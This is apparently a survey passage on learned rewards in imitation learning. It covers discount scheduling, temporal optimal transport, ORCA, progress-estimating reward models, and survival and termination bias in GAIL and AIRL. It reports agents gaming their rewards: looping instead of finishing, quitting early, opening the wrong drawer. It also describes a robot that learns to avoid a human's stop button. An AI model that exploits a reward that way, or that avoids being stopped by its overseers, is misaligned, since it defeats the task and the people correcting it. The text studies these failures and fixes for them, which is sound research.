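Complete success has the highest return at every gamma, so an agent that could already do the whole task would have no reason to sweep. But a robot that is still learning has to go through failed attempts first. Suppose it always grasps the ball but carries it to the basket in only a fraction p of its attempts. Without discounting, its average return is −4.5 + 3.5p, which is better than sweeping only if p is above 66%. Below that, the training algorithm shifts the policy away from grasping, so the robot rarely gets to practise carrying.

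With a smaller gamma, later rewards count for less. In this example, a failed grasp outscores a sweep when gamma is below about 0.79. Training then favours continued grasping, even though the robot can't yet do anything useful with the ball.

Liu and colleagues argue that hand-written rewards usually avoid this problem. A programmer would give a positive reward only when the gripper holds the ball, so an empty gripper would earn nothing by moving to the basket.

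### Raising gamma as the learner improves

But a small gamma also makes the learner neglect the end of the task. Liu and colleagues therefore start with a small gamma and raise it as the learner masters more of the demonstration, a method they call automatic discount scheduling (ADS). ADS uses a *progress recogniser* to estimate k, the number of steps for which the learner can already follow the expert.

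1. **Match the frames.** For each frame of the learner's run, the program finds the most similar frame in a demonstration and notes its number. A perfect copy gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and unrelated behaviour gives a jumble.
2. **Measure the order.** The program finds the longest increasing subsequence, the longest list of rising numbers that it can get by deleting some entries. For 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7 the length is five, from 1, 2, 4, 5, 7.
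3. **Compare with the experts.** The program does the same for pairs of demonstrations. If the learner's score over the first k + 1 steps is at least 90% of the lowest score for any pair of demonstrations, k goes up by one.
4. **Set gamma.** The new value is gamma = α^(1/k), with α at 0.2.

The formula sets gamma so that the reward right after step k has a weight of 0.2, which is gamma to the power k. All later rewards have smaller weights. When k is 3, gamma is about 0.585, as shown in the last column of the table. Gamma reaches 0.9 when k is about 15 and 0.99 when k is about 160.

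Liu and colleagues tested ADS on nine Meta-World tasks, with ten demonstrations per task and eight training runs per method. ADS had the best final success rate on seven tasks and learned from fewer interactions on every task except locking a door, where all the methods did badly. In their abstract, they claim an improvement on all nine. The gains were largest on tasks with strong progress dependency, such as basketball and pulling a lever.

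Several comparisons support their explanation. Adding ADS to a version of GAIL that uses only observations improved it on five of nine tasks, so the problem is not specific to optimal transport. ADS also beat four fixed values of gamma, from 0.9 to 0.99, and two schedules that raised gamma at a preset pace. On the basketball task, the gamma set by ADS rose and then levelled off while the robot was learning to grasp and lift the ball, as it should if the recogniser detects that the robot is stuck.

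Liu and colleagues also tried training on shortened demonstrations and lengthening them over time. This worked better than plain optimal transport but worse than ADS. If the program underestimates the learner's progress, a shortened demonstration provides no feedback on the next steps, while ADS only reduces the weight of that feedback. Using the recogniser's score as the reward worked poorly, perhaps because it doesn't measure how closely the frames match once they are in order.

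### Restricting which frames can match

Another approach is to change the reward instead of gamma. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, point out that optimal transport ignores the order of the frames. (They are not the Fu and colleagues who devised AIRL.) Suppose the expert stays in one place for two frames and then moves to a second place. A learner that starts in the same place, moves to the second and then returns spends the same number of frames in each, so it also gets a perfect total reward.

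They also note that the reward for a step depends on what happens after it, because the plan covers the whole run. Two runs that begin identically can get different rewards for the same opening steps, which makes it harder for the learner to estimate what an action is worth.

Their method, TemporalOT, matches each of the learner's frames only to expert frames within ten steps of the same moment. It also compares sequences of three frames instead of single images, which makes the cost less noisy. Removing either change made the results worse. Fu and colleagues gave every method only two demonstrations and moved the goal in every episode, which made the tasks harder than in Liu and colleagues' tests. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

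| Task | OT, gamma 0.99 | OT, gamma 0.9 | ADS | TemporalOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.0 | 76.6 | 42.2 | 94.4 |
| Push a bottle with a stick | 0.0 | 48.8 | 20.0 | 97.6 |
| Insert a block in a hole | 29.0 | 11.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Open a window | 54.0 | 22.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| Push a cylinder | 14.2 | 7.0 | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 27.8 | 35.5 | 35.9 | 61.1 |

The basketball result strongly supports Liu and colleagues' diagnosis. With the same reward, lowering gamma from 0.99 to 0.9 raised the success rate from 0% to 76.6%. On the window task, the same change cut the success rate by more than half, so no single value of gamma suits every task.

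In the table, the automatic schedule did no better on average than a fixed gamma of 0.9. It was also unreliable. On the stick task, its results had a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what one perfect run and four complete failures would give. With two demonstrations, the recogniser has only one pair of experts to compare, which may not be enough to set a good standard.

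TemporalOT did much better than ordinary optimal transport at the same gamma of 0.9, but it relies on the learner and the expert moving at about the same speed. When Fu and colleagues sped up the basketball demonstration by keeping only every second frame, the success rate fell slightly, from 94.4% to 91.8%. When they kept only every fourth frame, it fell to 43.8%.

Some failures remained even at the right speed. On the block task, the arm copied the expert's movements and finished in the right place, but without the block. The block was almost the same colour as the table, and the image network barely detected it. Fu and colleagues show similar runs in which the arm misses a door handle, a cylinder or the stick.

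### Stalling and dawdling

Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, studied demonstrations whose pace differs from the learner's because the expert pauses or the video speeds up. They treat each frame as a subgoal and use small grid worlds to show how three rewards fail. Optimal transport ignores the order of the frames, so a learner that goes round a loop the wrong way gets as much reward as one that goes the right way. The other two rewards account for order but fail in different ways.

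*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) matches the two videos in order. The first frames must match each other, and so must the last, but any number of learner frames may match one expert frame. A learner can therefore wait at an intermediate subgoal without penalty until the end of the run. TemporalOT prevents this by giving every subgoal an equal share of the learner's time, but then it rewards a slow learner that runs out of time before finishing.

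An invented example shows both problems. A learner moves along a row of cells, at most one cell per step, and its run has nine frames. The demonstration has three frames, which show the expert in cells 1, 2 and 6, because the video skips ahead at the end. The cost of a match is the number of cells between the learner and the expert. There are three learners:

- The finisher goes straight to cell 6 and stays there, so its frames show cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6.
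- The staller goes to cell 2 and never leaves.
- The dawdler spends three frames in cell 1 and three in cell 2, then moves on and gets as far as cell 5.

| Learner | Reaches cell 6? | DTW reward | TemporalOT reward | ORCA reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | Yes | −4 | −12 | 4.57 |
| Staller | No | −4 | −14 | 0.15 |
| Dawdler | No | −4 | −6 | 0.62 |

The rewards in the table are undiscounted totals. The TemporalOT column uses the narrowest possible mask, which matches three learner frames to each expert frame, and does not divide by the number of frames.

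Under time warping, the finisher loses 4 points because the cells between 2 and 6 don't appear in the demonstration. The staller also loses 4 points, but all on the last frame, which has to match cell 6. Discounting then makes stalling the better choice because the staller's penalty comes so late. With gamma at 0.9, the staller's return is −1.72 and the finisher's is −2.92. A lower gamma helped with basketball, but here it makes the problem worse.

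Under TemporalOT, the dawdler scores highest because it is in the right cell at the right time for the first six frames. The finisher loses points for being ahead of schedule.

### Scoring ordered coverage

The last column of the table shows Huey and colleagues' own reward, ORCA (Ordered Coverage Alignment). It estimates the probability that the learner has reached every subgoal so far in the right order. Let P(t, j) measure how closely the learner's frame t matches subgoal j. It equals exp(−λd), where d is the distance between the two images and λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A perfect match scores 1. The coverage of the first j subgoals by time t is

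C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and P(t, j) × C(t, j − 1).

The first term lets the learner keep the coverage it already has. The second multiplies the coverage of the earlier subgoals by the match to the current one, so a poor score on an early subgoal lowers every later score. For the first subgoal, coverage is just the best match so far. The reward at time t is

R(t) = C(t, last − 1) × P(t, last).

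The reward is the coverage of all subgoals before the last one, multiplied by how closely the learner currently matches the last one. It uses the current match because the learner should stay at the goal instead of reaching it once and leaving.

With λ at 1, the finisher starts in cell 1, so C(1, 1) is 1. It is one cell short of cell 2, so C(1, 2) is exp(−1), or 0.37. In the second frame it reaches cell 2, and the coverage of the first two subgoals rises to 1 and stays there. Its reward is then exp(−4), or 0.02, and increases to 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37 as it approaches cell 6. It earns 1 for each of the last four frames. The staller also has full coverage of the first two subgoals, but it stays four cells from the goal and earns 0.02 per frame.

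Huey and colleagues prove two results about ORCA. If two runs are identical except that only one reached the previous subgoal before the next one, that run gets a higher reward when it reaches the next one. A run that moves towards the next subgoal also gets a higher reward at that moment than one that stays put. Both results compare rewards at a single moment, so neither guarantees that the run with the highest total reward does the task.

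### How well ORCA works

Huey and colleagues tested the rewards on ten Meta-World tasks, with one demonstration per task. They kept the first fifth of each video at normal speed and sped up the rest by five to ten times. They scored the learner by its return for actual success as a fraction of the expert's, so it scored higher if it finished early and stayed successful. They repeated the tests with demonstrations at normal speed.

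Other tests required a simulated humanoid to raise or lower its arms without falling over. The score was the number of steps, out of at most 120, on which the pose was right. The demonstrations had ten frames that blended the starting pose into the final one. Every method also received a reward for staying upright, so none relied on the video alone.

| Method | Meta-World, altered speed | Meta-World, normal speed | Humanoid |
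|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.10 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.67 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.55 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

With altered speeds, ORCA raised the Meta-World average from 0.11 to 0.50. On the humanoid tasks, the paper's abstract reports an improvement from 6.55 to 43.3 over the best frame-matching method. The appendix, however, gives plain optimal transport 14.67, so the real improvement was about threefold instead of more than sixfold. (For ORCA without pretraining, the main text gives 62.9, but the four task scores average 62.7.)

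In the normal-speed column, TemporalOT's mask had no clear benefit over ordinary optimal transport, although it had helped a great deal in Fu and colleagues' tests. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Huey and colleagues used one demonstration instead of two and measured return instead of success at the final step.

### Pushing the bottle without the stick

In the table, pretraining means the learner spends the first half of training on TemporalOT's reward and then switches to ORCA's. The stick task, in which the robot has to pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle, shows why this can help. Without pretraining, ORCA's policy pushed the bottle with the arm and left the stick where it was. The arm starts close to the stick, so the early frames already match the expert's fairly well, and the robot can collect high scores for the remaining frames.

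The row of cells shows how skipping a step can earn more under ORCA. Suppose the learner has to stay in cell 2 for three frames, perhaps to grip something, and so reaches cell 6 only in frame 8. Its total is 2.61. Suppose another learner could jump from cell 1 to cell 6 in frame 2. Its coverage of the second subgoal stays at 0.37, the credit for having been one cell away, so it earns 0.37 per frame for eight frames, or 2.95 in total. Multiplying the scores reduces the reward for a learner that misses a step, but a near miss that saves enough time can still earn more than doing every step.

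TemporalOT's policy is slow and also fails the stick task, but it spends time near every subgoal. Starting from that policy, ORCA learned to grasp the stick quickly and finished with 1.25 times the expert's return. This pretraining made ORCA worse on the humanoid tasks, where TemporalOT hardly worked. On the task of holding both arms out, ORCA scored 72.7 without pretraining and 8.5 with it.

Neither version of ORCA solved every task. With altered video speeds, ORCA scored 0.00 on pushing a cylinder with pretraining and 0.02 without. Huey and colleagues attribute the low scores to the cylinder's small size, which makes the image comparisons noisy. ORCA also scored 0.01 on basketball with pretraining and 0.07 without, and returning the video to normal speed did not help. When ORCA's agents failed, they usually followed the expert's general movements but missed details such as lining up the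 gripper with the object.

Better ordering can't fix one remaining error. If images of a full gripper and an empty one have nearly the same features, a run without the ball covers nearly all the subgoals in the right order.

### Looking at objects instead of the arm

One remedy is to leave the robot's arm out of the comparison. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) represents each video frame as a graph of objects and the distances between them, with the robot removed, and gives extra weight to objects that have moved. The reward measures how far the current arrangement of objects is from the one at the end of the demonstrations, and a classifier adds a bonus when the task looks finished.

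In one simulated task, the robot had to open a box and put two shoes in it, one after the other. Two earlier methods for learning rewards from video, XIRL and GraphIRL, opened the box in 66.2% and 60.0% of runs, but neither ever got the first shoe in. GORDON completed the whole task in 81.5% of runs, and averaged 74.4% over four long tasks that the two earlier methods never completed.

Removing the robot was only part of the reason. GORDON also splits the task into stages where the reward jumps suddenly during the demonstrations, trains a separate reward and policy for each stage, and uses a motion planner to move the arm into position between stages. The bonus was also essential, raising the success rate of the policy for the first shoe from 2.5% to 98.8%.

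The same experiments weaken Liu and colleagues' claim that hand-written rewards usually avoid the problem. A single policy trained on a hand-written reward, with full access to the simulator's state, opened the box in 96.2% of runs but never placed a shoe. With a separate hand-written reward for each stage, 68.7% of runs succeeded. Dividing the task into stages may therefore matter as much as where the reward comes from. It is also unclear how well GORDON would work outside a simulator, because the simulator supplied the position of every object and identified which parts of the scene belonged to the robot. Moderate random errors in those positions did not make the reward worse at separating success from failure.

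### Estimating progress instead of matching frames

Much of the work from 2026 trains a model to watch a robot and estimate how much of the task it has completed. The reward is either this estimate or the increase in it. The simplest training label is the share of the demonstration that has elapsed, so a frame halfway through a successful video is labelled as 50% progress.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains the weakness of this label. In a successful demonstration, progress goes up with time, so training a model only on such videos does little to teach it what a setback looks like. If the robot drops a cup, the model may keep predicting progress, which rewards the policy for the movement that caused the drop.

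Their remedy uses recordings in which people and a language model have marked stalls, drops and recoveries. The reward model learns that the robot has made less progress after the cup falls than just before the fall or after picking the cup up again. Nobody has to decide how much progress remains after the fall. On four simulated tasks, average success over training was 36.7% with these comparisons and 19.6% with time labels alone. Labels that only ranked whole runs against each other did not help, at 19.4%.

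On three insertion tasks with a real robot, 30 minutes of training with the model led to 60.0% success, compared with 37.8% for the best rival learned reward. The model is still far from reliable at detecting setbacks. On held-out recordings of setbacks from which the robot did not recover, it satisfied 54.5% of the required comparisons, up from 41.6% with time labels alone. Nie and colleagues limit the damage from its mistakes by adding its estimate to a true signal of task success.

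Other teams create failures artificially. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) inserts random actions into simulated demonstrations and plays parts of real videos backwards. With its model as their only source of reward, robots that started with random behaviour learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks. With rival models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they learned fewer than ten. However, the progress label in simulation is partly based on the distance between the gripper and the object, so the training data still reward getting close without grasping. *ProgAgent* (2026) needs no labelled failures. It lowers the model's estimates and its confidence on any run that isn't an expert's, which could also penalise a learner that has found a good method of its own.

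### The wrong drawer

A progress model can detect drops and stalls and still reward the wrong task. *Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model whose progress estimate falls sharply after a drop and levels off when the robot stalls. In its examples, the estimate also stays low when the robot smoothly does something other than the instructed task.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that this last ability can fail. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of runs in which the robot failed by opening the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward was the simulator's own record of success, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

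Robometer had looked accurate before training. Given one successful and one failed run, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failed run had opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this problem because most failed runs hardly moved any drawer and were easy to recognise.

The explanation resembles the one for the basketball task. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the attempts it replaces. Sweeping the ball away scored higher than dropping it, and opening the wrong drawer scored higher than opening none. Luo and colleagues applied this rule to a second task, in which the robot had to stack one of two cubes. Before training, they predicted that the reward would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three layouts. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of runs in that layout and did not rise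 in the other two.

The drawer problem also appeared on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training in simulation on Robometer's reward. To address this, Luo and colleagues redraw each video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then score it again, so that opening the wrong drawer gets no reward. With this reward, success in simulation rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method works only if the program can identify the objects and redraw the scene as if the unmentioned ones hadn't moved.

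Even after a run ends, these models can have trouble judging whether it completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave the highest score to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of clearly placed on it.

In *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts the original order of shuffled frames from a short stretch of the learner's run. The reward is the correlation between the predicted and true orders, rather than an absolute progress score, so it is higher when the learner's behaviour looks like steady progress. On Meta-World, this reward was sometimes high for plausible movements that did not complete the task, and adding a GAIL-style discriminator improved the results. If the stretches are very short, a learner that moves back and forth can also keep collecting reward without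 getting closer to the goal.

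## Rewards that pay the agent for not finishing, or for quitting

An agent can collect more reward by going back and forth than by finishing the task, even when the learned reward recognises the expert's behaviour correctly. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so staying in the episode longer never lowers the agent's total reward and usually raises it. If the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, the agent can therefore collect more by not reaching it. This is called *survival bias*. Using log D as the reward creates the opposite problem, *termination bias*. Every step gives a negative reward, so the agent can lose less by ending the episode early, even by falling over.

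*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traces both biases to the same convention. A training program stops adding up rewards when an episode ends, which is equivalent to giving the agent zero on every later step. A programmer who writes a reward by hand can allow for this, for example by adding a bonus for reaching the goal. In adversarial imitation learning, nobody sets a value for the end of an episode, so it defaults to zero. Whether the agent then prefers ending the episode to continuing depends largely on the formula that turns D into a reward.

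### A detour that outscores the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues' example has three states, called 1, 2 and the goal. The expert moves from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. The learner moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. For each kind of move, a perfectly trained discriminator compares its share of the expert's moves with its share of the learner's.

| Move | Expert's share | Learner's share | D | Reward, −log(1 − D) |
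|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| From 2 to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.099 |
| From 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With gamma at 0.99, the expert earns 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099, or 1.78. The learner earns 0.693 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.693 + 0.97 × 1.099, or 2.44. The learner earns more because going back lets it collect the reward for the expert's first move twice, even though the discriminator makes no mistake and the wasted move earns nothing. The expert earns more only if gamma is below about 0.73. (Kostrikov and colleagues print base-10 logarithms, 0.3 and 0.477, which shrink both returns by the same factor.)

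Further training corrects this far too slowly. The discriminator does raise the reward for moves that the learner makes too rarely, but if the learner goes round n times before finishing, the reward for reaching the goal is only log(n + 2), while the reward for moving from 1 to 2 stays at 0.693. Finishing is better than another round only when the reward for reaching the goal exceeds about 34.5, which would take nearly a thousand trillion rounds per episode.

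Ho and Ermon proved that the ideal game ends with the agent matching the expert's occupancy, but their proof does not rule out this problem. Orsini and colleagues note that the usual reward formulas correspond to matching the expert's behaviour only if all episodes have the same length.

### Looping at the last step

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, make the argument more general. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and zero for anything else. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal. If it finishes, it earns R. If it steps back and forward for ever, it earns R on every second step:

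γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²).

This is at least R whenever γ² + γ ≥ 1, that is, when γ is at least 0.618. The threshold doesn't depend on the length of the task. On a ten-step task with γ = 0.99, the expert earns about 9.6R, while an agent that takes the first nine steps correctly and then loops earns about 54R.

The calculation assumes that the agent can undo its last move and that the episode has no time limit. A time limit reduces the gain but doesn't remove the incentive, since going round once and then finishing earns 1.97R instead of R. A gamma below 0.618 would remove it, but at 0.6 a reward ten steps away has a weight of only 0.006, so the goal would have almost no effect on the agent's choices for most of a long task.

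The learner that waited at a subgoal under dynamic time warping lost nothing by waiting. Here the agent gains with every round.

### Quitting to avoid further losses

To see how a log D reward encourages quitting, suppose the goal is ten steps away and falling into a pit next to the start also ends the episode. Even a perfect copy of the expert has a D of 0.5 on every step, so its reward is −0.69 per step, and with gamma at 0.99 the total for the whole route is −6.6. Jumping into the pit takes only one step. If the discriminator gives the jump a 1% chance of being the expert's, the total is −4.6, so the agent does better to jump.

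The discriminator could prevent this by giving the jump a probability below about 0.13%. On a 50-step route, the probability would have to be around one in a trillion. A regularised discriminator trained on a limited number of recordings is unlikely to give any input such an extreme probability.

AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, and Jena and colleagues call such a reward *neutral*. In their ideal case, the expert's action earns R and any other action earns −R, which removes both the bias towards quitting and the bias against finishing. Jumping into the pit earns −R, while the full ten-step route earns 9.6R. At the last step, finishing earns R, while going round once before finishing earns −R + 0.99R + 0.98R, or 0.97R.

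However, a slightly smaller penalty for the step back, 0.96R instead of R, would make looping worthwhile again. The formula also isn't neutral in practice at the start of training. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained policy from the expert, so most of the learner's early rewards are negative. AIRL then has much the same effect as log D, and learners often end their episodes early instead of learning to imitate.

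### Hopping without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much an agent can gain from the sign of the reward alone. They replaced GAIL's discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 on every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. This was better than behavioural cloning, which learns from demonstrations, although the agent had none.

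The constant reward produced this result by teaching the robot not to fall. Hopper's own scoring gives one point for each step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so the robot would score about 1,000 for standing still.

The same formula failed on tasks where the agent had to finish quickly. A simulated Kuka robot arm had to touch one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block until it was next to another. With GAIL's usual reward and 600 demonstrations recorded by people wearing virtual-reality headsets, the arm failed completely. It learned quickly once Kostrikov and colleagues added a learned reward for the end of the episode.

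### Giving the end of an episode a value

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) adds an artificial *absorbing state* that the agent enters when an episode ends and can never leave. A marker set to 1 identifies this state, and all its other measurements are 0. DAC adds the state to both the expert's and the learner's recordings, and the discriminator assigns it a reward as it does for any other state. The value of the last real action then includes all later rewards for staying in the absorbing state. If that reward is a constant r, they add up to γr/(1 − γ) after discounting. Using this formula directly made training much less stable, so DAC learns the value step by step from the recorded transitions.

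Suppose every episode in the three-state example now lasts 100 steps, including the time in the absorbing state. The expert spends 98 steps there and the learner that makes a detour spends 96, so a perfect discriminator gives the absorbing state a reward of 0.704. The move from state 1 to state 2 now earns only 0.405, because the learner makes it twice as often as the expert. The expert's return is 44.3 and the learner's is 43.3, because each wasted step now delays a reward instead of postponing the end of all rewards.

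The same change also counters termination bias. If the agent receives a penalty at each step, entering the absorbing state no longer stops the penalties. In Kostrikov and colleagues' tests, AIRL's formula also needed a learned reward for the absorbing state to keep agents from ending episodes early.

DAC also reuses stored experience from earlier in training, which cut the number of interactions with the environment by a factor of about ten on average. The experiments on the arm are meant to isolate the effect of how endings are treated, but the paper's pseudocode for DAC uses AIRL's reward formula, while the version that failed used GAIL's. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the formula.

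### Right exits and wrong exits

Jena and colleagues object that, in tasks that can end in more than one way, DAC's absorbing state looks the same after every ending. If the expert always ends at the goal, the discriminator learns to classify the absorbing state as expert behaviour, so an agent that ends its episode in a pit gets the same reward in that state as one that reached the goal.

Suppose that near the end of training, D is 0.5 for everything the expert does, including waiting in the absorbing state, and 0 for everything else. With GAIL's formula and gamma at 0.99, the expert earns 0.693 on every step forever, a discounted total of 69.3. An agent that jumps into the pit on its first step loses one step's reward and earns 68.6. An agent that steps the wrong way, comes back and then follows the expert to the goal loses two steps' reward and earns 67.9, which is less than the agent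 that jumped into the pit.

The discriminator still receives the jump itself as input. If the learner kept jumping, the expert's other moves would become rarer in the learner's data and their rewards would rise, so ideal training would eventually bring the learner back to the goal. The confusion also depends on how DAC represents the absorbing state. If that state recorded how the episode ended, the discriminator could distinguish the pit from the goal, though only for endings that the learner has tried or the expert has demonstrated.

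Jena and colleagues tested neutral rewards on five MiniGrid tasks, some of which had wrong exits as well as a goal, and reported better results than with existing versions of GAIL. Both biases do damage in these tasks, since an agent can fail by wandering or by leaving through the wrong exit. In other experiments, however, a neutral reward did much worse than a biased one on some tasks.

### Eight reward formulas on six tasks

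*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated movement tasks. The table shows five of the formulas, each used with five demonstrations. An agent that matches the expert scores about 1.

| Reward formula | Ant | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), never negative | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
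| D, from 0 to 1 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| exp(D), from 1 to 2.7 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| log D, never positive | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought and that the bias towards ending episodes is much more common. Their choice of tasks probably explains much of this. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode has the same length, and all five formulas worked. On the other four tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls or gets into a bad position, so a reward for staying in the episode happens to encourage what the task requires. None of the six resembles the Kuka arm task, where a good agent ends the episode sooner.

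The table also shows that a reward with the right sign can still fail. The formula exp(D) is always positive, but it failed on Ant and did badly on Walker2d. Wang and Li suggest that it gives too much reward to behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's. Results also depend on the training algorithm. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO, the algorithm used for the table, but very well with TD3.

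### When a benchmark measures the sign

An imitation method can therefore score well on Hopper either because it has learned how the expert moves or because it uses a positive reward on a task that favours long episodes, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests designed to expose this. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until ten steps have passed or move to a third state that ends the episode. The agent gets +1 per step in one test, so it should keep going, and −1 per step in the other, so it should stop as soon as possible. Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of GAIL on both tests, with demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two implementations matched the expert when long episodes were better but did worse than random when short ones were. The third matched the expert only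 when short episodes were better, and did worse than random when long ones were. Each implementation had as many steps of expert data as steps of training, so lack of data can't explain these failures.

Orsini and colleagues found the same effect on a much larger scale. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behaviour. GAIL's positive reward did much better on these tasks than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared when an absorbing state was added. They infer that the bias, rather than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning.

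With the absorbing state in place, AIRL's formula was the best on every task whose demonstrations came from a trained program, and log D was only slightly behind. GAIL's formula was still the best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. The learner's episodes on those tasks always lasted 200 steps, so survival bias can't be the reason. The human demonstrators stopped when they liked, so the learner could not match the length of their recordings exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's formula helps in this situation because its underlying measure of mismatch has an upper limit, but two tasks are too few to confirm this.

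The developers of imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, argue that an algorithm can solve some common benchmarks by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward, because the rule for ending an episode contains so much information about the task. In their view, an absorbing state only lets all methods exploit this information equally. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length. The developers recommend fixed-length episodes, in which the simulation continues after a fall or a success. In their paper on the library, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) also warn that varying lengths have confounded earlier evaluations.

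The developers allow an exception for tasks where the rule for ending an episode is trivial but the behaviour is complex. For example, if a robot must solve a Rubik's cube and its episode ends when it falls over, knowing that it should stay upright helps it very little with solving the cube.

In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) fixed the episode length for simulated movement tasks but let it vary for small versions of Atari games, because fixing it there made results much worse. On the movement tasks, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, AIRL's formula did slightly better than GAIL's. On the games, AIRL's formula and log D both did poorly. Chirra and colleagues think the mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end the game.

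Chirra and colleagues also used a language model to propose new reward formulas and evaluated 200 of them on the game Space Invaders. The best one gives rewards between 0 and 1 and beat the older formulas on the other games too. They attribute its advantage over GAIL's formula to smaller rewards for nearly random behaviour. When D is 0.12, GAIL's formula gives 0.127 and the new one gives 0.002. The sign of the reward can't explain the advantage, since neither formula is ever negative.

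But the new formula still has survival bias. In the three-state example, it gives the expert a return of 0.78 and the learner that takes the detour a return of 1.01. A search on a game where the player has to stay alive would probably not penalise this bias.

### How current systems handle endings

GAIL's original reward formula is still standard. The 2025 survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* gives it as GAIL's reward and describes a proposal to clip very large values. Clipping makes training more stable but leaves every reward at zero or above, so the agent still has an incentive to prolong the episode.

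A common solution is to add a reward for the task itself. The manual for the Unity game engine's machine-learning tools, *ML Agents Overview*, warns that GAIL encourages agents to stay alive for as long as possible. For tasks with a goal, it recommends combining a weak GAIL reward with a reward for success, and weakening the GAIL reward further if the agent appears to ignore the goal. For walking robots, *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) keeps the discriminator's reward between 0 and 1 and adds a reward for moving at the commanded speed, with penalties for drifting sideways and other unwanted movements.

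*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) adds a reward to AIRL that the agent receives only at the end of an episode. In its pedestrian task, success earns up to 100 points, in proportion to how much of the 30-second limit remains, so an agent that succeeds after 12 seconds gets 60. An agent that runs out of time loses 10 points, and collisions have a separate penalty. The added reward distinguishes good endings from bad ones, which DAC's single absorbing state can't do. But the designer has to specify success and failure by hand, so the demonstrations are no longer the only source of information about the goal.

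The end of an episode can also distort training when a person causes it. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert watches a partly trained robot and presses a stop button when it goes wrong. The robot then learns to need fewer stops while staying close to its earlier policy. In one test, the additional reward for avoiding stops was zero throughout, but a stop still ended the episode. The robot still learned to avoid stops, because each one cut off the rewards it would otherwise have collected. This loss outweighed everything else, and the robot's success rate collapsed.

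The remedy was to treat a stop as a *truncation*. The recording ends, but the program still counts the estimated value of the state that would have come next, so the robot no longer loses its future rewards when it is stopped. This suits interruptions that are not part of the task, such as a stop button or a time limit. It would be wrong for a robot that has fallen, because the fall makes its future worse.

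A language model can likewise end its answer after any word. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned language models with GAIL and other methods. In principle, a model trained with GAIL has an incentive to keep writing if its reward is never negative, and to stop at once if its reward is never positive.

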